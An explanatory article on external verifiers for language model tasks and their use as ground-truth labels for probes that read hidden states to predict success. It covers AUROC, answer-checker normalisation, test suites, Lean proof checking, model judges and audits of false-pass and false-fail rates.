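# External verifiers as ground truth for language model task success, and their use in testing whether internal states predict it

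## What external verifiers and probes are

An external verifier is a check outside a language model that determines whether the model's attempt at a task succeeded. Examples include a unit test for a program and a script that compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key. Developers use verifiers to score and train models. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, also record the numbers a model computes while it works on a task and test whether they predict the verifier's result.

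### One study from end to end

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did this with several models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics. One of their problem sets was MATH, a collection of competition problems with known final answers. They used 6,000 of these problems for training, 1,500 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

The model wrote one solution to each problem, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) so that the same problem always gives the same solution. A parser then extracted the final answer, and the solution passed if this matched the reference answer. The model solved 80.9% of the problems by this measure.

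The researchers also gave the model each problem and stopped it before it wrote anything. They saved the numbers it had computed by then. On the training problems, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to turn those numbers into a probability of passing. They used the validation problems to choose which layer of the model to read and at which position near the end of the prompt. Then they ran the chosen classifier once on the test problems.

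The probe reached an AUROC of 0.827, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier that saw only the words of the problem reached 0.760, and the length of the problem alone gave 0.70. So the model's internal states carry information about whether the parser will accept an answer the model has not yet written, but much of that information is also in the wording of the problem.

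The value of this result, like that of any study of this kind, depends on two things. The first is whether the verdict matches actual success, since a parser can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The second is whether a probe that predicts the verdict uses information about the run itself, since a classifier could do well on MATH merely by telling hard problems from easy ones.

### Runs, verdicts and what the researcher meant

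A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the prompt to the final output or action. The verifier checks the run and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, describes the verifier as a function that takes the prompt, the response, and a reference such as an answer key or a test suite, and returns 1 or 0.

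They distinguish that output from the reward the designer intends, and the same distinction matters when researchers use the verdict as a label for a probe. The verdict only approximates what the researcher means by success because, as they write, "a verifier is not an oracle". For example, a checker that compares strings marks 0.5 wrong when the answer key has 1/2, even though the researcher would call the run a success.

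Researchers choose the criterion for success. If a model reaches the right answer by luck through an invalid argument, its solution succeeds when the criterion is the final answer and fails when the criterion is valid reasoning. A parser that checks only the final answer passes the solution in both cases.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses a model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Researchers often read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole task by then.

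A probe is a small classifier that reads some property from hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual form is linear:

$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, and *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results, and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function then maps the total to a value *p* between 0 and 1. Training finds the *w* and *b* that give high values of *p* to runs that passed and low values to runs that failed.

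Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that a linear probe can read what a state encodes but is too simple to learn the task itself. A large classifier might extract a description of the problem from the hidden state and do part of the solving itself, so its success would reveal little about the model. Some researchers use small neural networks instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, started with a two-layer network, but their search over settings often selected a linear probe.

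Even a linear probe can memorise its training examples, though. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and trained on 80% of them at a time, or about 355 examples with 2,560 numbers each. With so many more numbers than examples, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce any pattern of passes and fails, even a random one. A good score on the training tasks therefore doesn't show that the probe can predict success on new ones, so researchers report its score on tasks left out of training.

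Di Cicco compressed the states and penalised large weights to limit memorisation, repeated the random split 50 times, and chose the layer using only the training data. Choosing the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. The mean AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

That study had one run per task, so no task could appear in both the training and test data. Researchers who take several runs or states from one task have to split the data by task, because those states resemble each other. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) reports making this mistake in an earlier paper, where examples from the same source item appeared in both training and test data and inflated the results.

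### AUROC by hand

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the easiest way to understand it is to count pairs. Suppose a probe has scored five runs:

| Run | Verdict | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.9 |
| B | pass | 0.7 |
| C | pass | 0.4 |
| D | fail | 0.6 |
| E | fail | 0.2 |

Three passes and two fails make six pairs of one pass and one fail. Runs A and B outscore both fails, which settles four pairs in the probe's favour. Run C outscores E but not D. The probe has ranked five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

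The same probe looks worse when measured by accuracy. If every score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the probe is right about A, B and E and wrong about C and D, which is 60%. Predicting "pass" every time would also score 60%, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH it would score about 81%. This is why AUROC is preferred when passes and fails are unequal in number. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), the probe's data held 1,600 problems that the model answered correctly and 400 that it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.93 on such data is informative, whereas 80% accuracy could come from predicting success every time.

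AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 5/6, even though the probe would then give run A, its highest-scored run, less than an even chance of success. AUROC also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In the MATH study each problem had one run, so every pair compared a solved problem with a different, unsolved one, rather than a good and a bad attempt at the same problem.

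### Before, during and after the run

Researchers read hidden states at three moments, and a probe answers a different question at each.

A probe can read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predict whether a run will succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues and Di Cicco both use probes this way, as do Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) in *No Answer Needed*. The probes in that paper were trained on trivia questions and predicted success on other factual datasets better than the models' stated confidence did. Because the hidden state at this point depends only on the prompt, ten different solutions sampled for the same problem all get the same score. The probe can estimate how often such runs succeed, but it can't identify which of the ten will.

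A probe used during the run monitors whether the attempt is going well. The model's internal state depends on what it has written so far, so two attempts at the same problem can get different scores. Zhang and colleagues cut the long reasoning of several models into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was right. For one model on MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at its best, close to the answer. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way into the chunk and 10 points lower at the halfway mark. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's score was high enough, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

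A probe applied after the answer is complete checks that answer. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), the model receives a finished program and a request to judge it, and the probe reads the model's internal state at the last token of that request. Such a probe may succeed because that state reflects a bug in the code. This would be useful where running the tests takes a lot of time or compute, but it isn't evidence that the model's internal states could have predicted the bug before the program was written.

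In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested probes at all three moments, reading hidden states before the first token, after each further tenth of the solution, and at the end. Their test sets held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would be 50% accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems, the probe was 76.4% accurate before the first token and 75.9% accurate with the whole solution available. The solution seems to have added nothing that this probe could use, which suggests that it was relying on information about the problem all along. For Mistral-7B on multiple-choice algebra, however, accuracy rose from 67.4% with nine tenths of the solution to 80.2% with all of it, probably because the last tenth contains the answer.

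A test meant to predict whether an answer will be correct can easily end up checking an answer that has already been stated. Kirin at first cut each solution at the line announcing the final answer and treated the text above it as if it did not yet contain an answer. A later audit found that 871 of 1,557 solutions to logic questions stated the correct conclusion above that line. Kirin then ran a new test using only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not stated an answer within those tokens.

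### Why the label comes from outside

A verifier is external if it uses neither the model's hidden states nor the model's evaluation of its own work. This excludes the probabilities the model gave to its own words and its reply when asked whether its answer was right. A second language model can be an external verifier. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each intermediate answer with the true one, and the model under study contributed only its text.

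One reason for the rule is to avoid circularity. A model computes its next-token probabilities from its last hidden state by a fixed formula, so a probe that predicted those probabilities would only recover something the model already computes. It would not show whether the model's confidence is related to success.

The other reason comes from the early experiments. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried two approaches in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The estimates were reasonably good when the prompt included worked examples and poor when it did not, and the models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were.

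In the other, the researchers trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The model produced 30 answers to each trivia question, and the researchers checked them by string comparison. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The researchers retrained the whole model for this, so it was not a probe in the sense used here. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school maths problems, a kind of task it had not trained on.

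Kadavath and colleagues were already concerned about both of the questions above. They credit Owain Evans with the example of a model that is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four and will look knowledgeable when its answers are checked. They also acknowledge in a footnote that the model might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" To test this, they compared two models with different training data on the questions that only one of them got right. Each model showed a little self-knowledge, since its average P(IK) was 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right.

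Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a separate small neural network on its hidden states to classify statements as true or false. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, mostly from reference tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" becomes false when the number is replaced with one from another row. They trained the network on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and reached an average accuracy of 71% with one language model and 83% with another.

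The model's own signals did far worse. When the first model was asked whether a statement was true, its accuracy never exceeded 52%. Its word probabilities were no better a guide to truth, because they depend heavily on sentence length and on how common the words are. "The Earth is flat" received a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than a longer, true sentence about water.

In most of this work the model only read sentences from elsewhere, so there was no run to judge. Azaria and Mitchell also tested 245 sentences that the first model had written itself. The best accuracy on these was 64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5 between true and false, and 71% after they used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off. Three people labelled the sentences using web searches. Di Cicco's 444 programming tasks did not need human labellers, because unit tests supplied a label for every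 run.

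## How each kind of verifier labels a run

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by how they check a response. Some compare its final answer with a reference, some execute it, as unit tests do, and some ask another language model to judge it. Agents, which are models that act through tools over several turns, often need a verifier that checks the state in which they leave their environment, and some runs need a human reader.

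### Answer checkers

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the model's text, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with the answer key. Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails* that each step is a design decision that can fail in its own way.

A checker has to find the model's final answer before comparing it with the answer key. Suppose the key is 1/2 and the model's solution ends with "The probability is 0.5." HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents a checker that looks for a boxed answer or for text near the word "answer", and otherwise takes the last number in the response, so it would extract 0.5. A stricter checker might find no answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to look for one fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists responses that this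 rule missed, including one that gave 1/9 after the words "So it's". The leaderboard marked such responses wrong even if the answer was right.

Normalisation removes differences in notation. Answer keys usually write fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language used in mathematics, where one half is `\frac{1}{2}`. HKUST NLP's checker rewrites 1/2 in that form, but the resulting text still differs from 0.5.

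Whether a verifier accepts 1/2 as equal to 0.5 depends on how it compares them. A string comparison fails the answer because the strings differ. A numeric comparison passes it because 1 divided by 2 is 0.5. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program to subtract one expression from the other and passes the answer if the difference simplifies to zero. This also works for expressions without a single numerical value, such as x + y and y + x.

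Verifiers that compare numbers need a tolerance because models round. The decimal 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by one part in a million. HKUST NLP's default tolerance for numbers is one part in a billion, so it would treat the two as different. One of the checkers that Xin tested allows one part in 10,000 and would match them, but it would also treat 10,001 as equal to 10,000. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a guide for building such checkers, recommends the simplest rule that still accepts every valid answer to the task.

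Details of the set-up can change the label. PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, has a parser for MATH answers that compares them symbolically if the Math-Verify library is installed and as strings if it isn't. The same code could therefore accept 0.5 for a reference answer of `\frac{1}{2}` on one computer and reject it on another. Xin found that two configurations of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a full stop after it, while a simpler string-based checker accepted both.

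### Tests and proof checkers

An execution check runs what the model wrote. For a short programming task, each test calls the model's function on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected value. The run passes if every test does. How the code is written hardly matters, since two very different programs can return the same values. But the tests cover only the inputs their author chose, so a function that is right on those inputs passes even if it is wrong on all others.

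Checking a repair to an existing program requires two groups of tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the model an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and the model writes a patch. The evaluation program then applies the patch and runs both groups. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, without breaking the tests that passed both before and after.

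A run succeeds only if all the tests in both groups pass. Suppose a calendar function crashes on 29 February. A patch that made it return the 29 February result for every date would pass the first group of tests but fail some in the second. Because the developers' fix determines which tests belong to which group, a patch that solves the problem differently can also fail, for example if a test checks for the exact error message the developers chose.

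Proof checkers leave less room for error, but they verify less than people often assume. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel doesn't certify anything about the ordinary-language problem that someone translated into that statement.

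The translation can contain errors that are easy to miss. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that looks right may mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one translation that kept an inequality but dropped the other half of the problem, which asked when equality holds. Another, from the CombiBench collection, assumed that no number below N is a period of W. Lean can refute that assumption trivially, presumably because 0 counts as a period of anything. Since anything follows from contradictory assumptions, a proof with no combinatorics in it would pass.

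The gap matters even more when the model writes the formal statement itself, because Lean can then confirm only that the statement is well formed. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests this task, the agent's statements compiled for 87.2% of problems, but only 57.7% met the paper's criterion for faithfulness. A probe trained on compilation labels would predict whether the model can write valid Lean, which is a different skill from understanding the problem.

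### End states for agents

An end-state check labels a run by its result. An agent may have many acceptable routes to the same result, so comparing its actions one by one with a reference list would fail good runs. In tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the model talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. Afterwards the harness compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task called for.

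Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and keep a chair from the same order. The run passes if the final database shows a return for the lamp alone, however many questions the agent asked. It fails if the agent returned both, even if the conversation reads well. The check can't detect a fault that doesn't change the final database, such as when an agent skips a required confirmation but happens to do what the customer wanted. For tasks on a file system, the check compares the final files with a target set.

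### Model judges and human reviewers

A judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to return a verdict. When given a reference answer, it works much like an answer checker, deciding whether two answers mean the same thing, but it can also handle phrasing that parsers aren't written for. Some pipelines use both methods. Hazy Research's *math500* describes an evaluation that first uses a judge to check equivalence, then falls back on extraction and normalisation if that step fails. The labels in one dataset can then come from two verifiers that assess answers differently, so it is useful to record which one produced each verdict.

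Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the solution is right. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes an audit of 105 solutions to questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems. The judge, a model from the GPT family, received the problem and the steps of the solution but not the answer key. It rejected 34 solutions, including 25 whose final answers matched the key and would have passed an answer checker. Some of those 25 may have reached the right answer through a faulty argument, but the judge may also have been wrong. The solutions it received left out some intermediate results, and no human checked its verdicts.

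A judge is less independent of the model under study than a test suite is. A test compares outputs with expected values, so its verdict doesn't depend on how confident or fluent the solution sounds. A judge reads the model's text, and it probably learned from much of the same material as the model. If both learned the same misconception, the judge will pass the model's mistake. This is a particular problem for probe studies, because the hidden states may well encode how familiar or convincing the answer is to the model. If the judge also finds the answer convincing, a probe can predict the judge's verdict without any information about whether the answer is true.

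Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes. Giving a judge a reference answer reduces the problem, because the judge no longer has to solve the task itself. A test suite also loses some of its independence if a language model wrote the tests.

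This is why some projects leave the final decision to people. In *M2F* (2026), which translates mathematical texts into Lean, model reviewers may prioritize statements for review, but only a human may accept one. The stated reason is that reviewer models can share the failings of the models that wrote the statements.

Human reviewers can also notice when a verifier checks for the wrong thing. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses programs to check whether a model has found a valid counterexample to a mathematical claim. An author independently judged 177 of the programs' decisions and disagreed with four. In one of the four, the claim was true and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed, but the program rejected the answer because it was designed on the assumption that one did.

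But human verdicts depend on how reviewers interpret the criterion. *Fyan* (2026) describes a formal statement that omitted the finite-dimension assumption. Experts accepted it because the source textbook makes that assumption throughout. A stricter audit rejected it because the assumption was not in the statement. Both sides understood the mathematics the same way but disagreed about how much context a reader may supply.

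### One output, four verdicts

To see these differences, suppose the problem is to find the probability of exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and the answer key is `\frac{1}{2}`. The model writes, "Either exactly one toss is heads or it isn't, so the probability is 0.5."

| Verifier | What it compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String match | The characters of 0.5 with those of `\frac{1}{2}` | fail |
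| Symbolic checker | The value of 0.5 with the value of the key | pass |
| Judge with the key, told to compare final answers | The meaning of the answer with the key | pass |
| Human, told to mark the reasoning | The argument with what a valid argument needs | fail |

The argument is invalid because it would also give 0.5 for the probability of two heads, which is 0.25. The human failed the run for that reason, while the string match failed it because of its notation, so the two labels agree only by coincidence.

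The string match has produced a false fail if a correct final answer counts as success, because it failed a run that meets the intended criterion. The symbolic checker and the judge have each produced a false pass if the argument has to be valid. The choice of verifier also changes what a probe can learn. A probe trained on the string match's verdicts could do well partly by detecting that the model is about to write a decimal.

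### Runs that stop early or make no sense to the verifier

Many runs never reach a proper answer. The model hits the limit on output length, writes something the verifier can't parse, or gives up. The kinds of verifier typically handle these runs as follows:

| Verifier | Stops at the limit | Can't be parsed | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Finds no answer, or takes the last number so far | Fail or error, depending on the tool | Fail, as nothing matches the key |
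| Test suite | Fail, as half a program rarely runs | Fail, with a syntax error | Fail, as the required behaviour is missing |
| Proof checker | Fail, as the proof is incomplete | Fail, with a compile error | Fail, if the harness rejects placeholders for missing proofs |
| End-state check | Compares the state reached so far | Ignores the text and compares the state | Compares the state as the agent left it |
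| Model judge | Either verdict, depending on its instructions | Often still interprets the text | Usually fail |
| Human | Can note that the run is unfinished | Can often tell what the model meant | Can note that the model gave up |

Verifiers can pass runs that stop early or do nothing. If a solution stops in the middle of a calculation and its last number happens to match the answer key, a checker that falls back on the last number will accept it. An agent that does nothing passes an end-state check if the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged.

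The researcher then has to decide how to record runs that stop at the limit. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 pass, 25 give a wrong answer and 15 stop at the limit. If the 15 count as fails, the success rate is 60%. If the researcher excludes them, it is 60 out of 85, or about 71%. If they stay in the data as missing values, the researcher can conclude only that between 60% and 75% of the runs would have succeeded with a higher limit.

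These choices give the probe different tasks. If the 15 count as fails, the label means "finishes with the right answer within the limit", and more than a third of the fails are unfinished runs. A probe can then do much better by predicting which problems lead to long solutions. If the 15 are excluded, the label means "is right, given that it finishes", and many of the harder problems drop out of the data. Either can be a sensible target, but a reader needs to know which one the study used. Raising the limit can also turn fails into passes without any change in the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed their small Qwen mathematics models 3,000 tokens per solution and the larger GPT-OSS-20B 131,072.

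Developers face the same choice when they use verdicts to train models. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising unfinished responses adds noise to the training signal, and that leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

Verification software differs in whether it distinguishes a failed extraction from a wrong answer. The old Open LLM Leaderboard counted a failed extraction as wrong, while CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns an error, separate from pass and fail, if it can't parse the solution or the reference. NVIDIA's guide recommends keeping extraction separate from comparison so that a missing answer isn't mistaken for a wrong one.

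Counting a verifier's crashes as rejections can distort an assessment of the verifier itself. One checker in Xin's study returned a verdict on only 87.3% of rewritten correct answers, but it accepted every one it could process. If its crashes counted as rejections, it would look too strict, when its fault is in parsing. The same mistake can make a verifier look better than it is, since one that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to reject them all. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that receive any verdict, alongside accuracy.

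In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) gave each model one agent run of at most ten turns per task, on shell, database and Python tasks, and trained probes on the results. They excluded 19 database tasks whose reference solutions were malformed or inconsistent, Python tasks on which the test harness crashed, and any run without a valid evaluation. Excluding tasks with broken references is safe because the fault existed before the run began. Excluding harness crashes is less clearly safe, because the model's own program may have caused the crash, for example by using up all the memory, and excluding the run would then remove a real failure from the data.

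### From verdicts to targets

Researchers often sample several runs of each task and combine the verdicts into one label. Let *v*ₖ be the verdict on run *k*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of runs, *K*:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

The other common targets are yes-or-no labels. A pass-at-*K* label is 1 if at least one of the *K* runs passes. A majority label is 1 if the verifier accepts the most frequent final answer among the *K* runs. A greedy label is the verdict on a single run in which the model takes the most probable token at every step.

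Five sampled answers to each of two problems show how these come apart. The correct answer to both problems is 12.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 12, 12, 15, 15, 15 | 12, 12, 15, 9, 7 |
| Estimated success rate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| At least one pass in 5 | pass | pass |
| Majority answer | fail (15) | pass (12) |

The model is right equally often on both problems, but on the first its errors concentrate on one wrong answer, which wins the majority vote. The greedy label can't be worked out from the table because it comes from a separate run, and always taking the most probable next token doesn't always produce the most common final answer.

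Pass-at-*K* is the most generous of the four. If each run independently succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one pass is

$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1-(1-s)^K$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *K* = 5, this is about 0.67, so a problem the model usually gets wrong will usually be labeled "pass". A single false pass also makes the whole label a pass.

With a majority label, the problem of equivalent answers arises again when the votes are counted, before the verifier compares the winning answer with the key. Suppose five runs give 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 1/3 and 1/3. If votes are counted by matching strings, 1/3 wins with two votes, even though three runs gave answers equal to one half. Voting hardly works for code, because two correct programs rarely match character by character. Lugoloobi and colleagues used pass-at-5 for their coding tasks and majority or greedy labels for most of their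 mathematics tasks.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.845 on the majority label from five runs, only about 0.02 higher than on the greedy label. They also conclude that yes-or-no success is easier to predict than the success rate, but their evidence is weak. They measured the first by AUROC, where chance is 0.5, and the second by rank correlation, where chance is 0, and they used different sets of problems. An AUROC of 0.8 and a rank correlation of 0.6 therefore don't show which target is easier to predict.

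Of these targets, only the greedy label is a verdict on a single run. The other three describe how a model does on a task over several attempts, so every attempt at that task shares the same label, which suits a probe that reads only the prompt. Testing whether hidden states distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task requires keeping the verdict on each run.

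## Audits: how often verifiers are wrong, and in which direction

An audit measures a verifier's errors. The auditor rechecks some of the runs the verifier has judged, using a more trustworthy method such as a human reader or a longer test suite, and counts the disagreements.

The second judgement is necessary because a log of outputs and verdicts doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which developers train a model on a verifier's verdicts. It shows that what developers can observe during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

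Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and model judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. These patterns have exceptions, and the reviewers conclude that the direction of error depends on what the verifier checks and who built it, rather than on the type of verifier. Their review is a good overview of the field, but the studies count errors in different ways, and some of the best-known figures are easy to misread.

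### Four ways to count the same errors

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and truly solves 900 of them. A full audit gives these counts:

| | Truly successful | Truly unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | 837 | 8 | 845 |
| Verifier fails | 63 | 92 | 155 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that the verifier fails, here 63 of 900, or 7%. The false-pass rate is the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes, here 8 of 100, or 8%. An auditor can also calculate the wrong-fail share, which is the share of fail verdicts that are wrong, here 63 of 155, or 41%, and the wrong-pass share, which is the share of pass verdicts that are wrong, here 8 of 845, or about 1%.

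Papers on answer checkers usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (0.99 in this example), and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted (0.93). The verifier here accepts 8% of wrong answers, but its precision is still high because the model seldom answers incorrectly.

The two shares also change with the model under study, even if the verifier stays the same. If a weaker model solved 500 of the 1,000 problems and the verifier's two error rates didn't change, only 7% of the fails would be wrong, but 8% of the passes would be.

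False passes are harder to measure than false fails when most runs pass. An auditor who checks 100 random fails from the table will find about 41 errors, enough to estimate the false-fail rate. Among 100 random passes, the auditor will find about one. Finding zero, one or two would be unsurprising, but those counts would imply false-pass rates of about 0%, 8% and 16%.

Many auditors therefore re-examine only the fails. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this during training. They use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, and scale up the number it overturns to estimate the false-fail rate. They treat every pass as correct, which is a fair assumption for a strict answer checker but would hide the main fault of a weak test suite, which is that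 it passes wrong answers.

### Answer checkers mostly reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited three widely used rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. Two people then independently judged 1,000 examples. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

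On answers from one strong reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on all four datasets. Average recall ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected between 7% and 14% of the correct answers. Recall depended heavily on the problems, and it was far worse on a fifth dataset of general-science questions:

| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
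|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The VERL checker ranks last because it mostly compares strings. The other two can parse mathematics, but they also fail when equivalence depends on context. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for an angle, the answer key is π/4, and the model answers 45°. In another, the key is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, and the model writes the formula out in full.

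GPT-4o's own mistakes may account for some of the rejections. It agreed least with the human annotators on Skywork-OR1 and general science, where recall was also lowest. But kappa was still 0.91 there, much too high for GPT-4o's mistakes to explain why a checker would miss half of the correct answers.

In a second audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a model write four solutions to each of about 250,000 maths problems. Prime Verifier, a popular checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models judged these again, and a rejection counted as wrong only if both considered the answer correct. This was true of 87,000 rejections, or 38.5%, which is the most quoted number in this literature. The researchers read 200 of the overturned rejections themselves and agreed with the models on all but one. They didn't read a matching sample of the rejections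 that the models upheld, so the true number of false fails could be higher.

The abstract of *TinyV* gives this as "over 38% of model-generated responses", which overstates the problem, because the figure is a wrong-fail share and covers only the rejected answers. The false-fail rate was probably much lower. Four solutions to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If every solution outside the 226,000 rejected answers passed, the checker failed 87,000 of about 861,000 correct answers, or 10%. The rate is higher if many solutions lacked an answer in the required format, but 10% is close to what Huang and colleagues found. Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% for a rule checker on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, again with no false passes. A false-fail rate of around one in ten therefore seems about right for ordinary maths answers. With a capable model, most answers are correct, so even that rate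 makes a large share of the fails wrong.

The most common cause of false fails in Xu and colleagues' data was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting came next, and then notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality. In the CN_K12 collection, more than half of the rejections were wrong. False fails of this kind vary with the type of question and the model's writing habits, rather than occurring at random.

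Xin tested checkers without a second judge by changing only the form of reference answers, for example by adding a line break or writing a fraction as a decimal. The rewritten answer is still correct, so a checker that rejects it is wrong. Xin applied 43 transformations, including some that did change the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of them.

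These percentages aren't error rates on real runs, as Xin acknowledges, because models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. About half of the rewrites used to test Math-Verify's default LaTeX configuration changed spaces or punctuation, and these accounted for 93.0% of its false fails. The configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewrites overall, whereas Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify recognised about 93% of correct answers from a real model. Xin's audit does show that the choice of configuration can matter as much as the choice of checker.

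It also measured the effect of one checker's loose tolerance, which treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its false-pass rate on these answers was 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 references were 10,000 or more. The rate would have been zero if all the references had been below 10,000.

### Test suites accept too much, or ask for the wrong thing

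*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu et al., 2023) is the classic demonstration that short test suites miss bugs. It introduced EvalPlus, which expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, about 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. The models in that study are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest, but any short list of tests has the same weakness.

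A longer test suite can reject a good program if it demands something the task never asked for. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and an added test passes in an empty list and expects a particular error message. A program that handles every non-empty list correctly could still fail. Gupta and Joshi cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a later study of MBPP, which is another set of short Python tasks. In that study, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were really wrong.

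The problem gets worse when a language model writes the added tests. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, Rajan (2026) examined tests that models had written to repair weak coding tasks. The tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference patch, which is the known correct fix. So a single type of verifier can err in either direction, with false passes when there are too few tests and false fails when the tests are badly specified.

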